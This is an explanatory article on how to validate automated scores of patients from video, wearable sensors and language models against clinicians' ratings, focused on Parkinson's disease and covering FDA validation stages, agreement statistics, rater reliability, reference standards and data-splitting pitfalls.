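# Validating Automated AI Assessments of People Before They Inform Clinical Decisions

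## What automated assessments of patients are and how agreement is measured

An automated assessment is a score or category that software assigns to a person based on a recording, a sensor signal or a text. Clinicians have long produced such scores by watching or questioning a patient and applying written criteria, and most of the software is designed to reproduce or refine those scores. Clinicians can use the results to decide whom to refer and whose treatment to change, and researchers can use them to judge whether a trial drug worked. Much of the work so far concerns Parkinson's disease, a progressive brain disorder that makes movement slower and smaller.

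In a typical case, a patient with Parkinson's sits in front of a camera and taps index finger and thumb together. Software returns a score from 0 (no problem) to 4 (can barely do the task), and a neurologist considers the score when deciding whether to change the patient's medication. Each of the several steps between the camera and the prescription can go wrong independently.

### From the recording to the decision

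The task and the score come from the MDS-UPDRS (Movement Disorder Society–Unified Parkinson's Disease Rating Scale), which the International Parkinson and Movement Disorder Society (2008) publishes. In Part III, the motor examination, an examiner gives 33 ratings of 0 to 4, covering speech, facial expression, rigidity, hand and leg movements, walking, balance, posture and tremor, so the total runs from 0 to 132.

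For finger tapping, the examiner rates each hand separately after the patient taps ten times, as fast and as wide as they can. One or two interruptions score 1, three to five score 2, and more than five, or one long freeze, score 3. Slowing alone, or taps that shrink as the sequence goes on, can lead to the same scores, so two patients with a 2 may have rather different problems. Examiners must use whole numbers and rate what they see, even where arthritis or an old stroke interferes. They also record whether the patient's medication is working at the time ("on") or not ("off"). A camera cannot cover all of Part III, because the examiner tests rigidity by moving the patient's limbs and balance by pulling the patient sharply backwards by the shoulders.

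*Interpretable and granular video-based quantification of motor characteristics from the finger-tapping test* (Zarrat Ehsan, Tangermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, built from 4,073 videos of 446 patients at one clinic, and shows what happens at each step.

The recording comes from an ordinary camera at 25 or 50 frames per second. Errors can arise when the hand drifts out of frame or one finger hides another. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues removed such videos, along with badly lit ones, before the analysis, so their results apply to screened recordings. A clinic would need its own rule for handling videos that fail screening.

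Next, hand-tracking software marks the wrist, the thumb tip and the index fingertip in every frame. The system divides the distance between the two tips by the length of the palm, so that taps don't appear wider when the hand is closer to the camera. This gives a curve that rises and falls with each tap. The system computes 12 movement features from the curve, including the average width of the taps, their speed, how much they shrink or slow over the test, and the number of interruptions. Camera angle can distort this step. Some earlier systems used the angle between thumb and finger instead of the distance. When Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues used that angle in their own pipeline, accuracy fell from 56% to 50%.

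A classifier trained on clinicians' scores of other patients then turns the features into a severity score. Too few examples of severe disease can make this step unreliable. Only 72 of the videos had a score of 4, and partly for that reason the researchers merged the five scores into three classes: mild (0–1), moderate (2) and severe (3–4). The classifier chose the correct class 56% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Most of its errors were off by one class.

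A one-class error can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a clinic reviews medication whenever the score reaches 3. In this dataset, clinicians scored 63% of the videos as either 2 or 3, so most scores are right next to the threshold, and software that rates slightly too high will wrongly place many patients at or above it.

At the last link, the neurologist can misread a correct score. The patients in this study averaged a Part III total of 35.4 before taking their medication ("off") and 29.6 after ("on"). A neurologist who compared last year's "on" score with today's "off" score would see an apparent worsening of about six points in a patient whose disease had not changed.

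### Wearable sensors and language models

Wearable sensors record patients in ordinary life, whereas a video of finger tapping captures a few seconds of a patient trying hard. In *Clinical Validity of Wrist‐ and Trunk‐Worn Sensor‐Derived Data Models in Parkinson's Disease*, Sun, Day and colleagues (2026) studied ten patients who wore small accelerometers on the trunk, the wrist or both for up to a week. Software cut the trunk signal into ten-second windows and labelled each one as lying down, sitting or standing, walking, or some other activity. The labels gave measures such as daytime hours spent lying down.

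This covers far more of a patient's life than a clinic visit, but the numbers are harder to interpret. For one participant, the trunk sensor recorded 7.9 hours a night lying down, while the wrist sensor recorded 3.0 hours asleep. Sun and colleagues attribute such gaps to limb movements in bed. Both figures could be reasonable summaries of the signal, but a doctor who took the wrist figure as actual sleep time might start treating insomnia in someone who simply moves their arms a lot in bed.

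Language models assess people from what they say. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, had 11 models read 189 interviews and rate the speakers on an eight-item depression questionnaire, which the speakers had also filled in themselves. This method uses no sensors and need not produce intermediate features that a clinician could inspect. The score depends on the model, the wording of the instructions, the format of the answers and the rule that turns the output into a number. Lin treated every combination of these choices as a separate rater, which gave 880 raters. The term can also be used this way for video and sensor tools, so that a rater is either a clinician or a fully specified piece of software, and changing the software's settings makes it a new rater.

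### Verification and the two kinds of validation

In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained the main terms for judging such tools in *Key Considerations for the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures*. A digitally derived measure is any measure computed from data that a digital device collects. The FDA wrote about outcomes in clinical trials, but the terms apply equally well to a tool in a clinic.

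Developers first have to fix the context of use, meaning the patients, setting, purpose and role in a decision for which they intend the score. For the tapping test it might be "people within five years of a Parkinson's diagnosis, filmed in a clinic by trained staff, as one input to a neurologist adjusting their medication". Evidence for that use does not carry over to videos that patients film at home, or to screening people who have no diagnosis. Abramson, in *FDA Weighs in on the Development and Use of Digitally Derived Measures*, advises developers to begin with the aspect of health that matters to patients and come to the sensor and algorithm afterwards. (Abramson directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence.)

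The FDA's running example is walking bout length, the length of a stretch of continuous walking, in patients with cardiovascular disease. An accelerometer measures acceleration, software converts acceleration into steps, and a defined rule groups the steps into bouts. The evidence comes in stages:

- **Verification** is evidence that the device measures its physical quantity accurately. Here the developer shows that the accelerometer's readings of acceleration are right.
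- **Analytical validation** is evidence that the algorithm turns the signal into the right clinical quantity in the target patients. The developer compares the step count with a reference measure, and does so in people with cardiovascular disease, because illness can change how a person steps.
- **Clinical validation** is evidence that the quantity reflects a meaningful aspect of health and follows changes in it. Bout length should differ between patients with milder and more severe disease, and it should change when patients or clinicians report a change in walking ability.

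The developer also has to justify choosing bout length over step count. One plausible reason is that a patient who gets breathless can reach a respectable daily total in short trips around the house and still be unable to walk to the shops.

A tool can pass one stage and fail the next. For example, one error the FDA lists is software counting a car ride as walking. The accelerometer may have recorded the car's motion accurately, in which case the tool passes verification but fails analytical validation. Other errors on the list invalidate earlier evidence, such as when a patient wears the device on the wrist instead of the hip, or an update changes the algorithm during a trial. The FDA expects developers to provide more evidence for a measure used as a trial's main outcome than for an exploratory one.

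Sun and colleagues trained their trunk classifier on 40 healthy volunteers and tested it on the same group, leaving out one person at a time. They then correlated its output with clinical ratings in patients with Parkinson's. That correlation is evidence for clinical validation, but the study skipped the stage of checking the classifier's labels in patients. Without a separate record of what the patients were doing, nobody can tell whether a window labelled "walking" was walking in a person who shuffles. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues did compare their scores with trained raters' scores in patients with Parkinson's, but left open whether their features respond to medication or track the progress of the disease, which a neurologist adjusting a dose would most like to know.

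### Reliability and validity

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe reliability as the consistency of a judgement under the same conditions, and validity as its agreement with other measures of the same characteristic. The easiest test of reliability for software is to process the same video twice, and a fixed program will usually give the same score both times. Filming the same patient again ten minutes later is a harder and more useful test, because the camera position and the patient's performance also vary.

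Neither test measures validity. A program could be perfectly repeatable and still wrongly add eight points to everyone's total. To assess validity, researchers need to compare the automated score with another measurement, called the reference standard. For movement scores, this is usually a clinician's rating, which also has errors.

### The statistics of agreement

An invented example shows how much the choice of statistic matters. A clinician and a software program each give the same five patients a Part III total, and the clinic flags patients for a medication review if they score 35 or more.

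| Patient | Clinician's total | Software's total | Clinician flags? | Software flags? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 18 | No | No |
| B | 20 | 28 | No | No |
| C | 30 | 38 | No | Yes |
| D | 40 | 48 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 50 | 58 | Yes | Yes |

**Correlation** measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The common Pearson version measures how well the points fit a straight line, and the Spearman version compares rank orders. Both are 1.0 here, even though the software is wrong about every patient, which is why Geijer and colleagues warn against using correlation to measure agreement. Correlation is still useful when two measures have different units, as when Sun and colleagues compared hours of lying down with clinical scores. They called a correlation of 0.7 or more strong, but only eight participants had trunk data. With eight people, a rank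 correlation has to reach about 0.74 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and the threshold would be higher after correcting for the many pairs of measures they examined.

**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the difference between two raters' scores, ignoring its direction. In the example it is 8 points. The **offset**, the average difference with its direction kept, is also 8 points because every error is upward. If the software had scored half its patients 8 points too high and half 8 points too low, the mean absolute error would still be 8 but the offset would be zero. The distinction matters because subtracting a constant from every score removes an offset but does not reduce the scatter in the errors.

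**Limits of agreement** show both at once. Bland and Altman introduced them in 1983, and in the systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, 85% of the agreement studies used their method. The limits are the mean difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a bell curve, and their size does not depend on how high the score is, about 95% of them fall between the limits. In the example the differences do not vary, so both limits are 8. For the software that errs 8 points in either direction, the limits are roughly −16 and +16. *TRIAGE* gives a more realistic case, in which one method read 27 units lower than another on average, with limits from about 95 units lower to 41 higher. The calculation does not determine whether such limits are tolerable. Researchers have to decide that beforehand on clinical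 grounds, as *Medical Diagnostic Tests* points out.

The **intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients, usually between 0 and 1. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, distinguish two versions for data in which one rater may score higher than another:

*Absolute agreement = patient variance ÷ (patient variance + offset variance + noise variance)*

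*Consistency = patient variance ÷ (patient variance + noise variance)*

In the example, the patient variance is 250. The two raters' averages, 30 and 38, have a variance of 32, and there is no noise. Absolute agreement for single ratings is therefore 250 ÷ (250 + 32), or about 0.89, and consistency is 1.0. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing both, because a consistency figure well above the agreement figure is a sign of an offset. If a study reports "the ICC" without naming the version, readers cannot check for an offset.

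Many researchers regard an ICC above 0.8 as good, so an 8-point error for every patient would pass easily. The ICC is high because the five patients' totals differ so much that the offset is small by comparison. If the clinician's totals were 26, 28, 30, 32 and 34, and the software's were still 8 points higher, the patient variance would drop to 10 and the absolute-agreement ICC to 0.24. The software's error would be the same as before, and it would flag four patients where the clinician flagged none.

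**Weighted kappa** suits ordered categories, such as a single item scored from 0 to 4. Plain kappa takes the agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It counts ratings of 1 and 2 as the same disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4, whereas weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a five-category scale, a one-step disagreement gets 0.75 of full credit with linear weights and about 0.94 with quadratic weights. Both schemes began as ad hoc choices, according to *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, and the choice between them can change the conclusion. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, which compared patients' ratings with physical therapists', the same data gave a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with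 quadratic weights.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose two raters agree about 94 of 100 people. If each rater flags 50 people, kappa is 0.88. If each flags only 5, kappa falls to 0.37 because much more agreement is expected by chance. It is therefore risky to compare kappas between a specialist clinic with many severe cases and a general practice with few.

**Sensitivity** and **specificity** describe decisions, so they need a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag. With the clinician's flags as the reference, the software in the example flags both patients who need a review, so its sensitivity is 100%. It leaves two of the other three unflagged, so its specificity is 67%. The third, patient C, gets a medication review only because of the offset.

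The **AUC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a score ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Studies differ in which groups they compare. In *Computer Vision Analysis for Objective Motor Assessment in Parkinson's Disease*, one finger-tapping feature distinguished 32 patients from 10 healthy people with an AUC of 0.93. *AI Video Analysis in Parkinson's Disease*, a systematic review, reports an AUC of 0.81 for a system that sorted patients into two levels of severity. That task is more relevant to a neurologist whose patient already has the diagnosis.

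In the invented example, the AUC is 1.0 because patients D and E both score above A, B and C. Adding 8 points to everyone's score doesn't change that order, so the AUC can't detect an offset. Two of Lin's language-model raters had similar AUCs, 0.81 and 0.80, but at the questionnaire's standard cut-off, one would flag 24 people in every 100 for possible depression and the other 80.

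## Establishing the clinician ratings that serve as the reference

When researchers measure how well software agrees with a clinician, they treat the clinician's score as correct. But two trained clinicians who watch the same patient often give different scores, and software can't match both. Before judging the software, researchers need to know how much the clinicians disagree and how much of that disagreement they can remove.

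### How much clinicians disagree

Chakraborty, Trushenski and colleagues (2026), in *PARQ*, had three experts independently score videos of 48 patients with Parkinson's doing eight tasks from Part III. Pairs of experts gave exactly the same score between 34% and 58% of the time. They agreed less on tasks with more visual cues. The researchers counted two cues in the scale's instructions for getting up from a chair, six for finger tapping and seven for walking. A rater has only a few seconds to take in all six finger-tapping cues, so two raters may well notice different things.

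Chakraborty and colleagues designed their software with this in mind, so it predicts both the average and the spread of the scores that experts would give a video. Its accuracy was 90% on tasks where the experts mostly agreed and 80% on the others. Comparing those figures with the experts' 34% to 58% is unfair to the experts, because the software was predicting the mean of three ratings, which varies less than a single rating. The output also depended on the program that tracked the patient's body. For one patient tapping their toes, three common tracking programs led to severity estimates of 1.02, 1.40 and 1.54.

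Raters agree only moderately on tremor, which should be easier to score because the scale defines its scores in centimetres. A tremor of less than 1 cm scores 1, 1 to 3 cm scores 2, 3 to 10 cm scores 3, and anything larger scores 4. In *Perioperative quantification of MDS-UPDRS-III tremor measurements in patients with Parkinson’s disease* (Smid, Elting and colleagues, 2026), two certified raters scored hand tremor in 64 patients who had been off medication for at least 12 hours. Kappa ranged from 0.44 for tremor during movement to 0.56 for tremor with the arms held out. Even experienced raters apparently find it hard to judge by eye how far a shaking finger moves.

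Trained assessors also disagree outside Parkinson's disease. The Motor Optimality Score–Revised rates young infants' spontaneous movements on video, from 5 to 28, and a score below 21 can lead to a referral for early treatment. In *Reproducibility of the Motor Optimality Score–Revised in infants with an increased risk*, Luke, Bos and colleagues (2025) had six assessors score 30 infants at about three months of age. All had advanced training and had practised in a weekly calibration group for at least six months. Their ICC was 0.56, and the limits of agreement ran from −11.5 to +12.1 points. Within those limits, one assessor could give an infant 24 and another 13, which fall on opposite sides of the referral threshold. Much of the disagreement came from a single item, worth up to 12 points, on the quality of the infant's small "fidgety" movements. Without it, the ICC rose to 0.69.

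Luke and colleagues nevertheless call the score highly reproducible, partly because the ICC "with consensus agreement" was 0.99. They calculated that figure using only the scores of assessors who had put the infant in the same severity category as the majority. Almost any scale would appear reproducible if the assessors who disagreed were excluded, so 0.56 is the figure that describes how reliable a single trained assessor's score is.

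Some groups of raters do much better. In *Using AI to Measure Parkinson's Disease Severity at Home* (2023), three neurologists rated webcam videos of finger tapping from 250 participants and reached an ICC of 0.88. They may have been more careful or better matched, but an ICC also rises when the patients differ more from one another. A validation team therefore has to measure reliability with its own raters, in patients like those it intends to assess, rather than rely on a figure from another study.

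### The ceiling on observed agreement

Rater error limits how well any software can appear to perform. We can derive this limit by treating each clinician's score as the patient's true severity plus a random error. A constant offset doesn't lower a correlation, so reliability here means the consistency version of the ICC, true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance).

Now suppose the software is perfect and always outputs the true severity. If the clinician's errors have nothing to do with true severity, they add nothing to the covariance between the two sets of scores, which is then just the true variance. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so:

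*Highest correlation = true variance ÷ (√true variance × √(true variance + error variance)) = √reliability*

If a rater's reliability is 0.70, the scores from perfect software would correlate with the rater's at about 0.84. If the software also had some random error, giving it a reliability of 0.90, the correlation could be at most √(0.70 × 0.90), or about 0.79.

Averaging several raters raises the ceiling because their independent errors partly cancel. With *k* raters of equal reliability *R*, the error variance of the average is one *k*th of a single rater's, which gives:

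*Reliability of the average = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)*

For three raters with a reliability of 0.70, this is 2.1 ÷ 2.4, or 0.875, and the ceiling rises to about 0.94.

| Raters averaged | Reliability, if one rater's is 0.50 | Ceiling | Reliability, if one rater's is 0.70 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.94 |
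| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Most of the gain comes from the second and third raters.

The formula helps explain a surprising result from Smid and colleagues, whose patients also wore an accelerometer on each index finger. An algorithm turned the signal into scores from 0 to 4. On the three items about tremor size, the algorithm agreed with the average of the two raters (kappa 0.74 to 0.83) much better than the raters agreed with each other. This is roughly what we would expect from a good sensor, because the average contains less error than either rater's score. The strength of the tremor signal correlated with the average rating at 0.81 to 0.85. If the raters' kappa of 0.56 stands in for reliability, the ceiling for two raters is about 0.85, so the sensor may already agree with these clinicians about as well as any measure could. This check is rough, because kappa is an imperfect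 substitute for the ICC and tends to come out lower with linear weights. For tremor during movement, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 0.78, which is below the observed correlation of 0.83.

The derivation also assumes that raters make independent errors. Clinicians who trained together may share a habit, such as excusing slowness in older patients. Averaging their scores does not remove the resulting bias, and software trained on those scores can learn it. The software might then exceed the calculated ceiling by copying the raters' mistakes.

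The ceiling is lower still for changes over time. Evers, Krijthe and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Parkinson's disease over time*, modelled repeated scores from 423 patients to separate lasting change from noise. They estimated the reliability of one patient's change in the Part III total over a year at 0.50 off medication and 0.23 on medication. An earlier study had found a test–retest ICC above 0.90 for the scale, but for differences between patients at one time. Software that measured lasting change perfectly would correlate with the clinical change scores at only about 0.71 off medication and 0.48 on medication. Extra raters would help less here than the formula suggests, because some of the noise comes from the patient having a good or bad day, which affects every rating of that examination. Examining the patient again on another day would help more.

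### Building a better reference

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends that when clinicians' judgements serve as the reference standard, developers report how many clinicians took part, their qualifications, the grading protocol, what information they had, what they were blinded to and how much their judgements varied. The FDA also wants developers to describe the remaining uncertainty, which published validation studies often leave readers to work out.

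A natural first step toward more consistent ratings is to train the clinicians. Kenny, Azizi and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-rater reliability of hand motor function assessment in Parkinson’s disease*, asked eight clinicians to mark the severity of hand movements on a 100 mm line. Their overall ICC was 0.51. The group then met for two hours to discuss the scale's instructions and four videos on which their ratings had differed widely. A few weeks later the ICC was 0.70. Some of that gain may not be due to the meeting, because the second round used ten new patients, two of the clinicians had dropped out, and there was no untrained comparison group. The gain was also uneven, with agreement reaching 0.92 for resting tremor in the right hand but only 0.25 for tremor of the moving left hand.

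Raters should then work alone, without information that would tell them what to expect. A neurologist who knows that a patient has just taken levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's, will tend to look for improvement. For *The CloudUPDRS smartphone software in Parkinson's study*, three neurologists scored videos without knowing the patient's medication status, clinical details or place in the treatment order, and without seeing what the other two had written. In the trial protocol *Cognitive training and promoting a healthy lifestyle*, one specialist rates all of a participant's videos without knowing which visit each comes from. If that specialist scores everyone a little high, the offset cancels when the researchers calculate each participant's change between visits, but not when they compare participants rated by different specialists.

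Repeated ratings are expensive, and many datasets have few of them. In the finger-tapping study by Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues, 3,699 of roughly 4,100 videos had a single rating. Among the rest, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic similar to kappa that allows for different numbers of raters, was 0.52. The researchers dropped videos on which raters differed by two points or more, to keep unreliable labels out of the training and test data. This makes sense for training but is a problem for testing, because clinics will still see patients whose videos are ambiguous. The single-rated videos presumably include similar cases, which nobody could detect without a second rating.

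*Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* recommends a better way to handle such cases when measuring chordee, a penile curvature that surgeons correct. Three blinded experts measure the angle in each image, the median becomes the reference, and the researchers flag any image on which the experts differ widely, for example by more than 10 degrees. They can then report results with and without the flagged images. By contrast, in *Using AI to Measure Parkinson's Disease Severity at Home*, the reference was the score that at least two of the three neurologists gave or, if all three differed, the rounded mean of their scores. Under that rule, ratings of 2, 2 and 2 and ratings of 1, 2 and 4 both become a 2, so the label alone doesn't show whether the neurologists agreed.

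Many teams use an adjudicator to settle disagreements between raters. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* provides a clear example to follow. Three retina specialists labelled each eye photograph independently. When they disagreed, they reviewed the photograph again after seeing one another's labels, and a senior ophthalmologist settled any remaining disagreements. The specialists never saw the software's output.

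Agreement figures calculated after such a process need careful interpretation. In *Subtle motor disturbances in PREDICT-PD participants*, two raters scored videos of 197 people, with an ICC of 0.78. They independently rescored the 24 people on whom they had differed by five points or more, which raised the ICC to 0.86. They then jointly scored the ten people on whom they still differed by that much, which raised it to 0.93. The final scores are probably better than the originals. But rescoring only the largest disagreements will nearly always raise agreement, so 0.78 is the fairer estimate of how reliable one rater is, and the one to use in the formulas above.

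Adjudication can go wrong in less visible ways:

- **The adjudicator sees the other labels.** In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, the senior expert saw three colleagues' labels before deciding, and the final label matched their majority in all 115 treated cases. The senior expert may have agreed with every majority anyway, but the labels can't show it.
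- **The adjudicator has less information.** In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, the first two experts had full charts and X-rays, while the adjudicator of the seven hardest cases had only written summaries. The same study had a sensible safeguard earlier on: a kappa below 0.60 between the first two experts would have sent them back for recalibration.
- **Nobody checks the cases on which the raters agreed.** In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, a cardiologist settled split votes among five readers of heart tracings and also reviewed a random sample of the tracings that the majority had called negative.

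This problem is most serious when the software's own output affects the reference ratings. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test software that reads eye images. In 17% of them, a single grader labelled the images, and some of those studies sought a second opinion only where the software and the grader disagreed. Suppose the two disagree on 20 of 100 images and the adjudicator sides with the software on eight. Measured accuracy rises from 80% to 88%. It could not have fallen, because nobody re-examined the 80 images on which the software and the grader agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of those.

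### Live examination or video

Reference scores also depend on whether the clinician examines the patient in person or watches a recording. *mHealth and wearable technology should replace motor diaries to track motor fluctuations* pooled three studies and found that Part III totals from video raters were on average 4.6 points lower than those from live raters, even with rigidity excluded from both. Software trained to match video raters would probably also score patients lower, and a clinic that applied a threshold based on live examinations would then miss some of them.

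Video raters can also agree with each other but differ from the clinician who saw the patient in person. In *Development of digital biomarkers for resting tremor and bradykinesia*, kappa between the live rater and one video rater was 0.33 for how constant the tremor was and 0.40 for its size, while kappa between the two video raters was above 0.6. If small tremors aren't visible on the recording, adding more video raters won't help detect them.

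Two examinations can agree well on the total score but poorly on a single symptom. *Remote levodopa challenge test in Parkinson's disease* compared a modified remote examination with the standard one and found ICCs for the total score of 0.89 off medication and 0.92 on medication, but an ICC of only 0.43 for tremor on medication. Treatment may have left so little tremor that patients hardly differed, which would by itself lower the ICC. Even so, a doctor tracking tremor could not rely on the ICC for the total score.

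Because an examiner must test rigidity and balance by hand, *Multimodal Remote Digital Phenotyping for Detecting and Tracking Early Parkinsonian Change* omits those items, which lowers the maximum score from 132 to 108. According to *Neurological Examination via Telemedicine*, a Part III total is still usable with up to three items missing, and a remote examination omits more than that. Researchers should therefore label a video total as a modified score and not compare it with ordinary Part III totals. When patients come to the clinic anyway, researchers can keep the full scale by combining in-person and video ratings. For *Effects of anti-parkinsonian medication on gait*, the examiner scored rigidity in person and a blinded colleague scored everything else from video.

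Whether clinicians should rate people from video or in person depends on what the study has to show. Comparing the software with video ratings tests whether it gets as much out of a recording as a clinician can. Comparing it with in-person ratings also tests whether the recording left out something important. The in-person comparison matters more for a tool meant to replace part of a clinic visit. A study with both kinds of rating can separate the software's errors from those caused by the recording.

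### When the software may be right and the clinician wrong

In an agreement study, every disagreement counts against the software, although some may be the clinician's mistake. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues took 34 videos on which their software and the clinician differed by more than one point and had a new assessor, who knew neither score, rate them. The new score matched the software's in 27% of cases and the original clinician's in 31%, and fell between the two in the other 42%. Some of the software's apparent errors were therefore probably errors in the clinician's ratings. But the new assessor also rated by eye on the same scale, so this check could not show that the software had detected something clinicians miss.

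In the study by Smid and colleagues, the algorithm gave several patients the maximum score of 4 on the item for how much of the time a resting tremor is present, while the clinicians' average was between 1 and 3. The accelerometer may have picked up tremor too small to see, or the researchers, who used healthy volunteers' recordings to set the threshold for "tremor present", may have set it too low. The algorithm also used only ten seconds of data, while the item covers the whole examination. Any of these would produce the same pattern of scores. The sensor had better test–retest reliability (0.90, against 0.74 for the clinicians), but that doesn't show its scores were right, because a threshold that is too low would produce the same error each time.

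When the software and the clinicians disagree, deciding which is right takes evidence from outside the ratings. One kind is later diagnosis. Researchers can follow the people who were classified differently and count how many in each group develop the disease. Whoever makes the diagnosis must not know the software's score. In a small example with human raters, from PREDICT-PD, neurologists outside the study diagnosed Parkinson's in seven participants, and both video raters had picked out all seven while blinded. Luke and colleagues recorded infants' development at age two, but 30 infants were too few to test how well the scores predicted it.

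**Known treatment effects** give a quicker answer. Levodopa reduces slowness and tremor in most people with Parkinson's, so a better measure should separate recordings made before and after a dose more clearly. *Deep learning for objective estimation of Parkinsonian tremor severity* (2024) describes a video model, trained on 2,742 assessments from five centres, whose scores followed the effects of levodopa and of deep brain stimulation (electrical stimulation through implanted electrodes). That is good evidence that the model responds to real change. To show that it does so better than clinicians, researchers would need blinded clinicians to score the same recordings, and would need to vary whether patients were filmed first on or off treatment. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues always filmed patients before the dose and then after it, so in data like theirs the effects of practice or tiredness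 could be mistaken for a drug effect.

**Instrumented measurement** works best when the rating scale uses physical units. If a video tool reports a 4 cm tremor and the clinician's score implies less than 3 cm, a sensor of proven accuracy can show which is closer. Disagreements about finger tapping are harder to settle this way. An instrument can measure tapping speed, but the scale gives no numerical cutoff between "slight" and "mild" slowing.

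Without evidence of this kind, a developer could explain away any disagreement by claiming that the software detects more than clinicians do, and no result would count against the tool. Even if the software proved more accurate, clinicians could not assume that existing thresholds apply to its scores. As Kenny and colleagues note, doctors typically look for a 33% improvement in the MDS-UPDRS after levodopa before they recommend deep brain stimulation. That threshold is based on what clinicians can see. A sensor that also measures tremor they cannot see would give some patients a different percentage, so researchers would have to determine again which percentage predicts a good result from surgery.

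## Comparing automated movement scores with clinicians' scores

Researchers can run the software on patients whom clinicians have already rated and see how closely the scores match. In the Parkinson's studies below, the ICC between software and clinicians ranges from 0.31 to 0.91. Some of that variation comes from differences in the software, and much of the rest comes from which patients the researchers filmed, how they divided the data, and how they handled recordings the software couldn't process.

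### How a video becomes a score

The approach described earlier for finger tapping, from tracked points to movement features to a trained model, also works for other tasks. Morinan, Dushin and colleagues (2023), in *Computer vision quantification of whole-body Parkinsonian bradykinesia using a large multi-site population*, applied it to the five limb tasks in Part III that measure bradykinesia, the slowness of movement typical of Parkinson's. A tracking program called OpenPose located 25 points on the body and 21 on the hand in every frame. The researchers then turned those points into one curve per task:

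- finger tapping: the distance between thumb tip and index fingertip
- opening and closing the hand: the area enclosed by the fingertips and palm
- turning the palm up and down: the rotation speed of a line from thumb to little finger
- toe tapping: the vertical distance between toe and neck
- stamping the foot: the distance between knee and neck

Scaling the distances and areas to the patient's estimated height corrected for distance from the camera. Someone still had to mark the start and end of each task by hand, and getting a score took about a minute per task.

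The software finds the peaks and troughs of each curve and computes 11 features. They cover speed, amplitude (the size of each movement), hesitations and decrement, which is the fading of movements as the patient repeats them. For decrement in amplitude, the software compares the last third of the movements with the first third:

*Decrement = (average amplitude in last third − average amplitude in first third) ÷ average amplitude in first third*

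If a patient's fingers open 10 cm at the start and 7 cm at the end, the decrement is −30%.

This formula makes decrement look easier to measure than it is. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues fitted a single trend to the whole tapping test and found that it barely differed between patients with low and high clinician scores. A patient who fades midway and then recovers has almost no overall trend. Amplitude, though, fell steadily as the clinicians' scores rose. A program can therefore match clinicians' scores fairly well while missing one of the signs they are supposed to look for.

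Morinan and colleagues converted the features into scores using random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each task, they trained four forests, one each to predict whether the score was above 0, 1, 2 or 3, and combined the predictions into a score from 0 to 4. Adding the scores for the five tasks on both sides of the body gives a total from 0 to 40.

Deep-learning systems learn directly from the tracked points instead of using hand-designed features. Han, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-enabled accurate assessment of gait impairments in Parkinson's disease*, trained a neural network this way on side-view smartphone videos of people walking. They had to correct the tracking data first, because the tracking program often mislabeled the left and right legs as they crossed. It also estimated the position of the far arm when the body hid it, and the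 estimates tended to resemble a healthy person's arm. Reduced arm swing is an early sign of Parkinson's, so these estimates could have made patients look healthier than they were. The researchers therefore deleted the hidden arm from the data.

### Designing the agreement study

The patients in a validation study should resemble those whom clinicians will assess with the tool and cover the full range of severity, including the difficult middle of the scale. Han and colleagues tested software on scores of 0, 1 and 2 only, so its accuracy on 3s and 4s is unknown. The three scores were about equally common, and most of the people with a 0 were healthy volunteers whose scores the researchers assumed to be 0. The software was right for 86% of the 0s and 88% of the 2s, but only 70% of the 1s. In a clinic full of patients with slight gait problems, its overall accuracy would probably be closer to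 70%.

**Each patient should be in only one part of the data.** If the same person appears in both the training and test recordings, the model can recognise that person's build or way of moving and repeat the score it was trained on. For *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment*, Segado, Prosser and colleagues (2026) ran another team's publicly available program for rating infants' movements and got an AUC of 0.86. They then noticed that the code split the data by recording instead of by infant. When they removed the overlap, the AUC fell to 0.60, not far above guessing.

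Morinan and colleagues had 1,156 assessments from 628 patients and don't report whether they kept each patient's assessments together when they split the data into training and test sets. Even within one assessment, the left hand could have been in the training set and the right hand in the test set. Their agreement figures may therefore be too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

Testing a model on patients it wasn't trained on isn't enough when the recording site predicts the diagnosis. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026) examines a walking dataset from three sites, only one of which recorded both people with Parkinson's and healthy controls. A model trained on all three could appear to detect Parkinson's when it has only learned to recognise the site. Researchers can check for this by measuring how well the site alone predicts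 the diagnosis, and by testing the model within the site that recorded both groups.

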